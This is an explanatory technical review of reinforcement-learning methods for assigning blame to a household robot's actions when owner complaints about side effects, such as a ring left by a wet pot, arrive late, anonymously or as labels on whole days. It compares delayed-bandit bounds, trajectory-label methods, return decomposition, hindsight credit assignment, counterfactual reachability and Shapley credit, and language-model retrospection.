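The formulas also leave out large constant factors. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two options that gave a reward 50 and 60 per cent of the time. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 rounds, one version of their algorithm took almost 250,000 rounds to rule out the worse option, which would be nearly 700 years at one pot a day.

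### Delay when actions have later consequences

In most housework, each action changes the state in which the robot takes the next one, so the task is not a bandit problem. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) extends the theory to episodes of several steps whose feedback arrives some episodes later. The delay again only adds a term to the regret, whether the learner updates its policy as soon as feedback arrives or waits until enough has arrived.

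However, the added term can be large. It grows with the product of the number of steps per episode, the number of states, the number of actions and the mean delay. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a mean delay of four episodes, that product is 20,000, and it is multiplied by a further factor that depends on the algorithm. An episode in this example can lose at most 10 units of reward, so losing 20,000 units is like losing all the reward from 2,000 episodes, or five and a half years of daily housework. This is an upper limit, and a real robot might lose far less.

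The late feedback in this analysis is also easier to use than an owner's complaint. Howson and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the reward for every action and that only the record of the episode comes late. They expect their result to extend fairly easily to unknown rewards, but each reward would still come matched to its step. The robot, by contrast, can store the record of Monday but doesn't know which part of it the owner dislikes.

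*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) allows the costs of actions to change arbitrarily and the delays to vary without a fixed limit. If the learner eventually receives the costs of all actions, including those it didn't take, its regret grows with √(N + D), where N is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. For 1,000 episodes with a delay of four each, this term is √5,000, or about 71, compared with about 32 without delay. If the learner receives only the costs of the actions it took, the general bound rises to (N + D)^(2/3), although it stays at √(N + D) when the costs follow fixed distributions. All these results assume that the costs arrive together with the trajectory they belong to.

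*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) studies the setting closest to the owner's anonymous complaint. The learner sees a separate reward total for each state, but not which of its past actions in that state contributed to it. This is as if the owner could say that a complaint was about something the robot did while holding a wet pot, but not what it did.

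Mondal and Aggarwal's algorithm divides time into stretches and always takes the same action in a given state within a stretch. The total feedback for that state then comes mostly from one action, with some left over from earlier stretches. When a person just presses "bad", even the state is unknown, so the total mixes contributions from every state and action in the stretch. Mondal and Aggarwal say their method no longer works in this case, and they leave fully anonymous feedback as an open problem.

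Even with partial anonymity, their guarantee is of little use for a household. With S states and A actions, the delay adds a term to the bound that grows with d(SA)³, where d is a limit on how much reward can be outstanding at any time. For 100 states and 5 actions, (SA)³ is 125 million. The designer also has to supply d in advance. An overestimate only increases the bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if d is set too low.

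### Assumptions that side effects break

The bandit results with fixed distributions assume that delays are independent of outcomes. Side effects probably break this assumption, because owners notice a large black ring sooner than a faint one. Early feedback would then exaggerate the average severity of the damage, and a robot that stopped learning after a few days would miss the faint marks. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* treats delays that depend on the loss as a separate case.

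The delays are unlikely to be independent either. If the owner goes away for two weeks, they won't see any of the rings from those weeks until they come back, and may then find 14 at once. Joulani and colleagues' bound on the number of outstanding signals assumes independent delays, so it doesn't cover this case. Raj's tests with irregular delays also used independent delays.

Anonymous feedback raises a further difficulty. Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that the learner receives the sum of all rewards due in a round, but an owner who finds 14 rings may well press "bad" only once. The robot would then count one complaint for 14 pots and conclude that wet pots rarely do harm. Separate pots may also leave overlapping rings, so even a careful owner couldn't count them.

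Designers often also need to know something about the delays in advance. Pike-Burke and colleagues' algorithm requires the mean delay or a limit on it. They point out that *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), which applies Chapelle's approach to bandit problems, requires the complete delay distribution. A designer could use millions of clicks to measure how long buyers take to make a purchase, but one household may produce only a few complaints a month. The delays would also change if the owner started using the dining room every day.

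Regret is also a poor measure of serious damage. These analyses put all rewards or losses on a limited scale, usually from 0 to 1. If a ruined floor counts as 1, a ring on a table might count as 0.001, and the robot would need about a million times as many trials to distinguish options that differ by 0.001 as options that differ by 1. Giving the ring a higher number would make it easier to learn about but understate how much worse the ruined floor is. The guarantees also allow the learner to try every option, so the robot could ruin several floors before the first complaint arrives.

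## Learning from labels on whole trajectories

An owner who can't say which action left a ring on the table may still know which day it happened, perhaps because the table was clean at breakfast and marked by bedtime. The robot can then attach the disapproval to everything it did that day and learn, from many such days, which histories lead to complaints. This kind of feedback is called a trajectory label because it judges a whole sequence of states and actions. If the robot has kept its record of the day, it no longer needs to estimate how long before the complaint the responsible action took place.

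Trajectory labels can also handle side effects that no single action causes. Mopping a floor and unrolling a rug are each harmless, but a rug unrolled on a wet floor may mildew within days. If the robot's state doesn't record whether the floor is wet, this side effect is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action. A designer could add wetness to the state, but only after learning about the mildew.

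A method that gives each action a fixed score and adds up the scores can't represent the problem with the rug, because the damage depends on the combination of chores. Suppose that four kinds of day are equally common: neither chore, mopping only, unrolling the rug only, and mopping followed by unrolling the rug. Only the last is labeled −1, and the rest are labeled 0. The scores with the lowest squared error are −1/3 for each chore, so the predicted labels are −1/3 for harmless mopping and only −2/3 for ruining the rug.

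### A small controller as memory

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called controller-assisted safe planning (CASP). CASP learns a finite-state controller from complete trajectories, each labelled none, mild or severe according to the worst side effect that occurred. The controller has a few nodes and occupies one at a time, and the current node summarizes what has happened so far.

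The designer supplies a labelling function that reduces each step to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a car is driving fast and whether it is in a puddle near pedestrians. If the controller is in node m and receives the combination of facts i, it moves to node n with probability δ(n | m, i). At the end of the trajectory, it outputs the label c with probability ω(c | m, i). For the rug, three nodes would be enough: one for a dry floor, one for a mopped floor, and one for a rug on a wet floor.

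The training labels don't reveal which nodes the controller should have passed through. Srivastava and colleagues therefore fit the probabilities by expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps:

1. Using the current probabilities, estimate how often the controller made each move in each trajectory, given the label at the end.
2. Reset the probabilities to match these estimates. For instance, δ(n | m, i) becomes the expected number of moves from m to n on receiving i, divided by the expected number of times the controller received i in node m.

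Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best. The controller learns to distinguish histories and the planner computes which actions to avoid, without any step that assigns blame to an individual action.

To plan, CASP treats each pair of a controller node u and an ordinary state s as a single state. If T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and L is the labelling function, then

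P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) × δ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′))

This provides the memory that the value function lacked in the wet pot example. A controller that has learned to track wet pots treats folding towels with a wet pot on the table and folding them without one as different states, so the planner can give them different values.

The planner searches for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the predicted frequency of each kind of side effect within a limit and the loss on the main task within an allowance called the slack.

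### Why CASP won the box-pushing test

Srivastava and colleagues tested CASP on a simulated agent that pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid, part of which is covered by a rug. Dirtying up to 25 per cent of the rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is severe. The agent can avoid both by wrapping the box in a protective sheet, which carries the same penalty as five moves.

Trained on 75 trajectories, a controller with eight nodes predicted the right label for 91.4 per cent of 305 new trajectories, and one with four nodes did so for 67 per cent. The main baseline was the earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, trained on approval of individual actions. A second version of this baseline had a perfect model of side effects. The table gives results over 10,000 simulated runs, with the limit on both kinds of side effect set to zero.

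| Slack | Baseline, learned model | Baseline, perfect model | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 95% severe, 2% mild | 2% severe, 95% mild | no solution found |
| 20% | 95% severe, 3% mild | 95% severe, 3% mild | none |
| 25% | 94% severe, 3% mild | 95% severe, 3% mild | none |

(The perfect model's result at 15 per cent is odd, because more slack should not make the damage worse. The two figures may have been swapped by mistake.)

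The second baseline rules out the conclusion that trajectory labels assign credit better than approval of single actions, because it still caused side effects in about 97 per cent of runs even though it had nothing left to learn about them.

The baseline failed because it divides the slack among states, allowing each a loss of only (1 − γ)ζ, where ζ is the total slack and γ is the discount factor. In a smaller test with a slack of 5 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.05 per state. Wrapping the box incurs a loss of 5, so the agent could never wrap it, although the total slack would have covered the loss exactly. CASP can use the whole slack at once.

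A simpler version of the large grid, in which every push over the rug counted as a side effect whatever the agent had done before, confirms this. The baseline still caused side effects in 97 per cent of runs, and CASP again caused none at 20 and 25 per cent slack. A test of credit assignment would have to run the same planner with a model learned from labels on single actions and again with a model learned from labels on trajectories.

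CASP's results are still encouraging, since 75 labels were enough to produce a plan that avoided the damage. In a driving task, 300 labelled trajectories had the same effect at all three levels of slack. But the agent knew in advance how its actions changed the world, and the designer's labelling function already included the relevant facts. A household robot would need one that included wet pots and wooden tables, which its designer may not have thought of. Srivastava and colleagues also leave errors in the labels to future work.

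### Blaming every step or only the ones that matter

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, do not use the labelling function. They train a recurrent neural network to predict the probability Ĉ that a trajectory has a side effect. The network processes the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary. They then compare two ways of using this prediction to change the policy.

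The first method needs no model of the world. It changes the probability of every action in the trajectory in proportion to Ĉ − d, where d is the rate of side effects that the designer will tolerate. If Ĉ is 0.9 and d is 0.05, the factor is 0.85 both for putting down the pot and for each fold of a towel. Low and colleagues say that this can lead to "over-correction", because a small part of the trajectory may be responsible for the side effect. The half-hour credit window has the same problem, which can occur here even if the network recognizes the pattern perfectly.

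The second way is to estimate how much Ĉ would change if the agent altered each action slightly. The change should be close to zero for the towels and large for the pot. Estimating it requires a model of how each action affects later states, but this model only has to predict where the pot will be, because the network has learned from the labels that wet pots on wood lead to complaints. The simulations used in impact measures had to predict the ring itself.

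Low and colleagues compared both methods on two tasks in which side effects depend on a sequence of steps. In one, a moving agent may spend at most one step in a dirty zone. In the other, a heating system must not leave a server room above 21°C for more than one step in a row. The goal was to avoid side effects in 95 per cent of runs. Spreading the blame over every step never met this goal in the first task and failed to settle on a policy in the second. The targeted method met it almost always in the first task and in most runs of the second.

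This is better evidence about credit assignment than the box-pushing comparison because both methods learned from the same labels. But the first method's updates are also noisier for other reasons, which may explain some of the difference in results.

Low and colleagues also ran a box-pushing task in which single actions caused the side effects. A mild side effect carried a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10. The average penalty was 59 when they spread the blame and 0.3 when they targeted it. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method scored 0.76 on this task, which supports the view that slack caused its failure against CASP.

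### Return decomposition

Another approach keeps the single score at the end of an episode but converts it into a score for each step, which an ordinary learner can use. Researchers call this return decomposition, the return being the total reward of an episode. The best-known method comes from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. They train a recurrent network to predict the final score from the steps so far. Each step then receives the change in the prediction:

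score for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

Suppose the robot puts a wet pot on the table on half of all days, 60 per cent of those days end with a "bad", and no other days do. At the start of the day, the network predicts −0.3. Putting the pot on the table lowers the prediction to −0.6, so that step scores −0.3. Putting it on the rack would raise the prediction to 0 and score +0.3. Folding towels doesn't change the prediction, so it scores 0. If the owner complains, the initial −0.3 and the step scores add up to −0.6, and RUDDER adds the remaining −0.4 at the end to reach −1.

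The scores always add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same. If the predictions are accurate, the scores also remove the delay, because no action changes the expected sum of later scores. The robot can then judge an action by averaging the scores it receives when it takes that action, instead of passing blame back one decision at a time.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER in a small grid where only the first two of 20 moves affected the reward at the end. Its advantage over eligibility traces and other methods grew exponentially with the delay. The gain was smaller across 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard learner raised final scores in 29 and lowered them in 23. It did help considerably in the four games the researchers chose for their long delays.

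A problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away" matters for side effects. If the ring is visible in the robot's camera images, the network can predict the complaint from the ring alone. Its prediction may then drop only when the ring appears, which would put the blame on folding the towel, the robot's action at that moment. RUDDER reduces this risk by giving the network the changes between consecutive states instead of the states themselves, so that it can't infer the whole history from the last state. However, the ring's appearance is also a change, so the network can still use it to predict the complaint.

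Training the network's early predictions as well should help. The version of RUDDER described in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) includes the network's error after every step in the training loss, which encourages the network to lower its prediction as soon as the pot touches the wood.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that wrong predictions can create spurious rewards. In the Atari games, they limited it to stretches of 500 frames. Five hundred decisions would not reach back from the owner's complaint to the pot.

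Later methods divide the score differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three of them. The first fits a score to each action so that the scores sum to the total, much like TAMER's summed error. The second gives every step an equal share, like a uniform credit window. The third is a compromise between the two that fits the total using a random selection of steps. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's principle to language models, dividing the credit for a right or wrong answer among segments of the model's reasoning.

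### Safety costs from labelled segments

Return decomposition starts from a numerical score, but a person may find it easier to mark a stretch of behaviour as acceptable or not. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method that learns from such labels. An evaluator sees a whole trajectory, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The method learns a cost for each state and action from these labels, and the agent then maximizes its reward while keeping its total cost below a known limit.

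If p(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these values over its steps. This product is hard to learn from directly because multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a result close to zero. For example, a thousand steps that are each 99 per cent safe give a product of about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues found that training on the product was unstable.

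They therefore give every step the label of its segment. With enough data, the estimate for an action becomes

p(s, a) = g / (g + b)

where g and b are how often the action occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The method classes an action as unsafe if p is below one half. Applied to the 100 half-hours in the earlier example, this gives 40/50 = 0.8 for folding towels and 4/22 = 0.18 for putting a wet pot on the table, so it classes both correctly. Clearing away the newspapers also gets 0.18, and the robot would avoid it for no reason.

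The fixed threshold also causes a problem when most segments are unsafe. If 60 of the 100 half-hours had ended in complaints, an action spread evenly over them, such as towel folding, would get 0.4, and the method would class it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues met this problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, so they used single-step segments there.

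They also used single-step segments in tasks where the agent briefly bumps into small obstacles. When they tried longer segments in one of these tasks, the method assigned blame to many more harmless states and performance dropped significantly. Whole-episode labels worked better in tasks such as staying inside a boundary or below a speed limit, where an agent could break the rule for many steps. Putting down a wet pot is one brief action in a long day, so it resembles the obstacle tasks.

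According to Chirra and colleagues, the method can mistake safe actions for unsafe ones but not the reverse, since an unsafe action always makes its segment unsafe. These mistakes may persist, because the agent avoids the wrongly blamed actions and collects no evidence that they are harmless.

With noticing latency, the method is no longer guaranteed to be cautious. Suppose, as in the dining room example, that 60 per cent of wet pots eventually draw a complaint and nothing else does. Once all the complaints are in, 40 per cent of the days with a pot are labelled "safe", so p is 0.4 and the method correctly classes putting a wet pot on the table as unsafe. But if the robot labels each day after one further day, only 13 per cent of the pots have drawn a complaint, so p is 0.87 and the method classes the action as safe.

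*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) keeps the product of probabilities but lets each factor depend on the history so far. Each factor is the predicted chance that the trajectory is still acceptable after a step, divided by the same chance before it. The cost of the step is minus the natural logarithm of that factor. If putting down the pot lowers the chance from 1 to 0.4, that step has a cost of 0.92, while a harmless step involving the towel has a cost of 0. TraCeS assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, which is true of a ring in the wood but not of every side effect.

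In 12 simulated tasks, TraCeS kept the average cost within the true limit without being given either the limit or the real costs. Its estimated costs peaked near the step at which the agent crossed the limit. In most of the tests, Low and colleagues labelled each trajectory at regular checkpoints, every 5 or 20 steps. An owner who judged the table at such checkpoints would first object 300 seconds after the robot put down the pot, so the cost would be assigned to that later moment. The learner would then have to trace the cost back to the robot's action, and the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments would reduce it to 5 per cent of its original value.

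Chirra and colleagues used a program to supply the labels. Low and colleagues ran one small test in which a person judged whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories per training run, TraCeS had fewer violations than the two methods they compared it with. But a fall is obvious at once, so the test did not involve slow or unnoticed damage.

### The limits of outcome-only feedback

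The number of labels needed is the most immediate obstacle. The table shows how many trajectories each method used for a task, and how long it would take to collect them in a household that produced one trajectory a day.

| Method | Labelled trajectories | Labels on each | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | 75 to 300 | 1 | 2.5 to 10 months |
| Low, Kumar and Sanner's recurrent network | about 200,000 | 1 | about 550 years |
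| Chirra and colleagues, whole episodes | 647 to 4,170 | 1 | 2 to 11 years |
| Chirra and colleagues, single steps | 2,912 to 7,892 | 100 or 1,000 | 8 to 22 years |
| TraCeS | 2,627 to 8,832 | 20 to 50 | 7 to 24 years |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods. When Low and colleagues gave TraCeS only 1,000 labelled trajectories, it still usually met its limits, but it also had training data from before the task began. CASP needed the fewest labels and relied most on knowledge the designer supplied.

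Theory suggests that needing many labels is sometimes unavoidable. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total for the episode. They construct problems with two-step episodes, in which the rewards depend on d features and the learner already knows how its actions change the state. With a reward for each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy. With only the total, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d.

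The difficulty here comes from adding the rewards together, not from a long delay, since there are only two steps. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the total is as hard as a known problem in which nearly every choice gives the same result, so most attempts give almost no information about which choice is best.

These are specially constructed problems, and other results are more favourable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that when a learner works from existing data that cover the relevant behaviour well, outcome labels are no harder to learn from than labels on each step, up to factors polynomial in the length of the episode. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that collect their own data, provided that a single mix of states and actions represents reasonably well what any policy would encounter. The extra data needed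 is then roughly proportional to the number of steps.

Both conditions are hard for a household robot to meet. With 28,800 decisions in a day, even a proportional increase is very large. Good coverage also requires data from otherwise similar days, some with pots on the table and some with pots on the rack, and a robot that always uses the table doesn't produce such data.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the total is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The damp rug example violates this assumption unless the state records that the floor is wet. CASP and the recurrent network of Low, Kumar and Sanner can represent such a side effect, but neither is guaranteed to learn it from a reasonable number of labels.

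Finally, all these methods require each label to be matched to the right episode. If the owner finds a ring on Friday and the robot labels Friday "bad", it may be mislabeling a day on which it used the rack. If the owner remembers that the table was clean on Sunday night, the robot can treat Monday to Friday as one long trajectory and label that. The label is then correct, but it covers 144,000 decisions, and nearly every week will include towels, sweeping and at least one wet pot. At one label a week, even CASP's 75 examples would take almost a year and a half to collect.

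## Finding the responsible action by hindsight and counterfactual comparison

A person who finds a ring on a table can rule out the towels without 75 labelled weeks, by asking what makes rings likely or whether the ring would be there if the robot had done something else. Several methods calculate an answer to one of these questions. They assign blame according to how much an action influenced the outcome, so a decision from 20 minutes ago can get more blame than the latest one.

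### Comparing two probabilities

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that eligibility traces use time as a stand-in for relevance. Their method asks how likely an action looks once the outcome is known, compared with how likely it was beforehand. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state x, and let h(a | x, z) be the probability that the agent had chosen a in that state, given that outcome z followed. By Bayes' rule,

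h(a | x, z) / π(a | x) = P(z | x, a) / P(z | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome after action a, divided by its probability under the robot's usual behaviour in the same state. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is 1. The credit for an action is the outcome multiplied by the coefficient

c = 1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)

Averaged over the occasions when the agent takes action a, this gives the advantage, Q(x, a) − V(x), which is the quantity that a person's signal is assumed to represent in COACH. The "1" contributes Q(x, a), the average outcome after a. In the other term, π/h equals P(z | x) / P(z | x, a), so averaging over outcomes cancels P(z | x, a) and leaves V(x), the average outcome under the usual policy.

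Suppose the robot is holding a wet pot, and its policy puts the pot on the table with probability 0.10 and on the metal rack otherwise. On 95 per cent of the evenings that led to a ring, the robot had used the table. The coefficient for the table is 1 − 0.10/0.95, or about 0.89, so a complaint worth −1 gives that decision −0.89. The robot folds towels half the time, whether or not a ring appears later, so the coefficient for folding is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.

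The method uses only the state at the decision and the eventual outcome, so the delay doesn't appear in the coefficient, and the robot doesn't need to keep track of the pot while it folds towels, as it would with a value function. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a short chain of states where the result of the first choice appeared only at the end, and the states in between looked the same whichever choice the agent had made. An ordinary learner that estimated values from those in-between states failed, while a version of the hindsight method that uses future states succeeded. That version also performed best when the researchers added random rewards along the way. The version that uses the total reward did no better than ordinary learning under that noise, because it first had to learn to model the noise.

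The coefficient measures blame relative to how often the robot already takes the action. It can't exceed 1 − π, so if a robot uses the table 90 per cent of the time, that choice receives at most 0.10 of the blame for a complaint, and if it always uses the table, the choice receives none.

Habits can also move the blame to a different action. Suppose the robot clears the newspapers off the table with probability 0.10 and always puts the pot there afterwards. Clearing the newspapers now gets the coefficient of 0.89, and putting down the pot gets 0. These coefficients are correct for the current policy, and a robot that stopped clearing newspapers would leave fewer rings. But if the owner cleared the table one evening, the robot would still put the pot on the wood.

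### Describing the outcome

The results depend heavily on what the agent counts as the outcome. If it uses the whole later state, and that state shows a pot on the table, the agent can infer with certainty that it put the pot there, so h is 1 with or without a ring. The agent therefore learns nothing about damage from the comparison. COCOA, an earlier method, avoids this by using later rewards as the outcome.

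*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that COCOA applies the hindsight comparison to future rewards but gives each action full credit for the reward that arrives immediately after it. If immediate rewards are mostly noise, this noise swamps the rest of the learning signal. The paper's method, R-HCA, applies the comparison to immediate rewards too. In a test with two options whose rewards differed by 1 on average and had a standard deviation of 5, this cut the variance of the learning updates from 5.99 to 0.11 when the agent chose each option equally often. When it chose one option 90 per cent of the time, the variance fell from 2.17 to 0.01. Both results assume that the agent knows h exactly.

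R-HCA also worked when it had to learn h. In one task, only the first of 50 decisions mattered. That decision raised or lowered the final reward by 0.02, while every other step gave a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. R-HCA learned the right first choice faster than COCOA, and both beat standard actor-critic learners. However, the training curves cover 500,000 steps, or 10,000 runs of the task, which would take 27 years at one run a day.

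The researchers varied the difficulty of a second task, in which the agent had to catch a falling object with a paddle that stopped responding after a set number of steps. With strong noise and a paddle that froze after four steps, R-HCA did well and the actor-critic learner failed almost completely. With weaker noise, the actor-critic learner was best at nearly every setting. It was also the best by a wide margin on a simulated lunar landing, where the reward combines speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this mixture makes it hard to infer which action a given reward was for.

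A "bad" button has the same difficulty, since the owner presses it for every kind of damage. Suppose only a fifth of complaints are about rings, and the rest have nothing to do with the pot. The share of complaints that follow a pot on the table is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27, and the coefficient falls to 1 − 0.10/0.27 = 0.63. That coefficient applies whenever a complaint follows a pot on the table, even if the owner was complaining about a broken vase.

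### Simulating the world without the action

Hindsight credit assignment learns from what happened on other evenings. An agent with a model of its environment can instead work out what would have happened this evening if it had acted differently. Impact penalties do this with the rollouts described earlier. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed version, which compares a simulated future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout.

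In one example, a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact immediately after the action, so comparing the next states shows no damage. Later, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing more, so no later action gets the penalty either. Comparing simulated futures with and without the original action does show the damage, because the vase breaks only if the robot puts it on the belt.

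Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step instead of at one chosen time, using

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(s_k)

where s_k is the state after k steps of inaction and V measures how easily the agent could still reach some other state from there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all such states. For a state with an unmarked table, V is 1 until the ring appears 300 seconds after the robot puts down the pot, and 0 from then on. The loss is γ³⁰⁰, which is 0.74 when γ = 0.999 and 0.05 when γ = 0.99. Folding a towel costs almost nothing by this measure, because the robot can unfold it.

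The method acts before any damage occurs and uses no complaints, but a robot could also run the comparison afterwards by going through its record and simulating the rest of the 20 minutes with and without each action. For the 1,201 decisions before the owner's press, this would take about 1.4 million simulated steps, which is feasible if the model is fast. The simulations would show no ring if the robot hadn't put down the pot, but the ring would still appear if it had skipped any one of the towels.

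In small grid worlds, the penalty prevented the bad behaviour that simpler versions caused, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to cancel out the penalty. But the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't practical in anything more complex than a grid world, because it covers every pair of states.

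Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A household robot would have the same problem if its gripper opened whenever it stopped acting. If it did nothing while holding the wet pot over the table, the pot would drop onto the wood. The table would get a ring either way, so the robot would get no blame for setting the pot down gently.

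### Dividing blame among several causes

Testing one action at a time overcounts blame when the damage requires two actions. In the mildewed rug example, the damage would not occur if the robot either skipped the mopping or left the rug rolled up. Each chore therefore gets the full −1, for a total of −2, although the owner complained only once.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, solve this by replacing the actions one after another and averaging each action's effect over every possible order. If the robot replaces the mopping first, the damage disappears, so the mopping gets −1 and the rug gets 0. In the other order, the rug gets −1 and the mopping gets 0. Each averages −0.5, which adds up to the one complaint, and folding towels gets 0.

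*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies this to whole trajectories. Its simulator replays the recorded run with some actions replaced. It reuses what happened as long as the state and action match the record, and draws new random events once they differ. Trying every combination of 1,201 actions would be impossible, so the method samples combinations, and each simulated run improves the estimates for all the actions at once.

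The replacement actions come from a baseline policy, which the designer chooses. Suppose a wet pot always marks the table and nothing else does. If the baseline is the robot's own policy, which picks the table 10 per cent of the time, the blame is −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9, close to the figure from hindsight credit assignment. If the robot always uses the table, this baseline again gives no blame. But a baseline that picks the table and the rack equally often gives −0.5 for the same robot, so this method can assign blame to an action the robot always takes.

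Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline behaviour matters in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step deserved similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour. When it was an agent that already knew how to walk to the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door deserved almost none.

Their learner did well in experiments, though all the tasks were tiny and the simulator was exact. In a task where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the rewards were very noisy, it succeeded every time. REINFORCE, a basic method that credits every action with the later reward, succeeded about 58 per cent of the time, and PPO, a widely used algorithm, about 5 per cent. In another noisy task, their learner also did better than hindsight credit assignment and RUDDER, but without noise several older methods matched or beat it.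 A third task required an unbroken sequence of correct choices, and only their learner coped with sequences longer than 10, although its results got worse as the sequences grew. In that task it used 16 simulated runs for each real one, so it needed fewer real runs but not less simulation.

### Language models that look back

A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, already has some knowledge of what water does to wood. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses such knowledge to score individual steps. The method, RICL, works with an agent that is itself a language model:

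1. The agent acts until the episode ends.
2. For each state along the way, a second model reads everything that followed and writes advice about what to do in that state.
3. The agent considers the same state again with the advice in its prompt, and RICL records how the probabilities of its actions change.

An action's score is proportional to log(π′/π), plus a constant for that state, where π and π′ are the action's probabilities before and after the advice. If advice about the ring lowers the probability of using the table from 0.10 to 0.01, the logarithm is −2.3 for the table and +0.1 for the rack. If the advice about towels leaves their probabilities unchanged, the logarithm is 0.

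In a one-dimensional world with a key at one end and a door at the other, RICL estimated advantages from about 10 trajectories as accurately as simple averaging did from about 1,000. In four grid-world tasks with written instructions, an agent trained on RICL's estimates needed about a tenth as much experience as PPO with a language model of similar size. The agent also outperformed GPT-4o mini, the model that gave it the advice. The language models used are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the results probably understate what the approach can do.

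The agent still learned when only 70 per cent of the advice was correct. But the wrong advice in that test came from flipping correct advice at random, and random errors tend to cancel out. A language model that is wrong about furniture would give the same wrong advice every time.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. The language model itself acts as the critic and evaluates each step given a successful outcome. To apply this to side effects, the designer would have to change what counts as the outcome, because if the outcome is a clean kitchen, putting the pot on the table looks like a useful step.

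Other researchers look for the step at which an AI agent's failed run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. It scores predictions by step accuracy, which requires the exact step, and by agent accuracy, which requires only a step by the agent that made the error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to find the single error without which the run could have succeeded, and not to choose a later step just because the failure became visible there. In the robot example, this guards against blaming the later step involving the towels. But the prompt also tells the model to prefer a step where the agent had enough information to act correctly, and there is no such step if the robot didn't know about water marks.

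### A single complaint about something new

In hindsight credit assignment, the agent has to learn h from examples. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open question. After the first ring, the robot has one example. If its model memorises that evening, h is 1 for everything the robot did and each action gets 1 − π, so the rarest action gets the most blame, whatever it was. The pot gets 0.90 and each decision to fold a towel gets 0.50. If the robot also happened to descale the kettle, which it does with probability 0.01, descaling gets 0.99.

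Designers can prevent memorisation by starting the model from the policy's own probabilities and letting it move away from them only when the data support it. But after one complaint, h would still be almost equal to π, so every coefficient would be close to 0 and the robot would learn almost nothing.

More complaints help, but the robot may not be able to combine them. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the correct h changes whenever the policy changes, so agents usually train h only on their latest experience. If rings appear once a month and the robot's behaviour changes weekly, the robot may never have more than one example that fits its current policy.

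The methods that locate errors in AI agents' runs can also need a lot of data. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses for comparison a system trained on 2,500 failed runs in which the faulty steps were labelled. Researchers are trying to do without such labels because it is easy to record whether a run failed, but finding the decisive step takes a lot of expert work (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains only on successful runs, then looks for faulty steps in failed ones. A robot's successful runs would include many evenings when it put a wet pot on the table and finished its chores, so this method might not identify putting the pot there as a fault.

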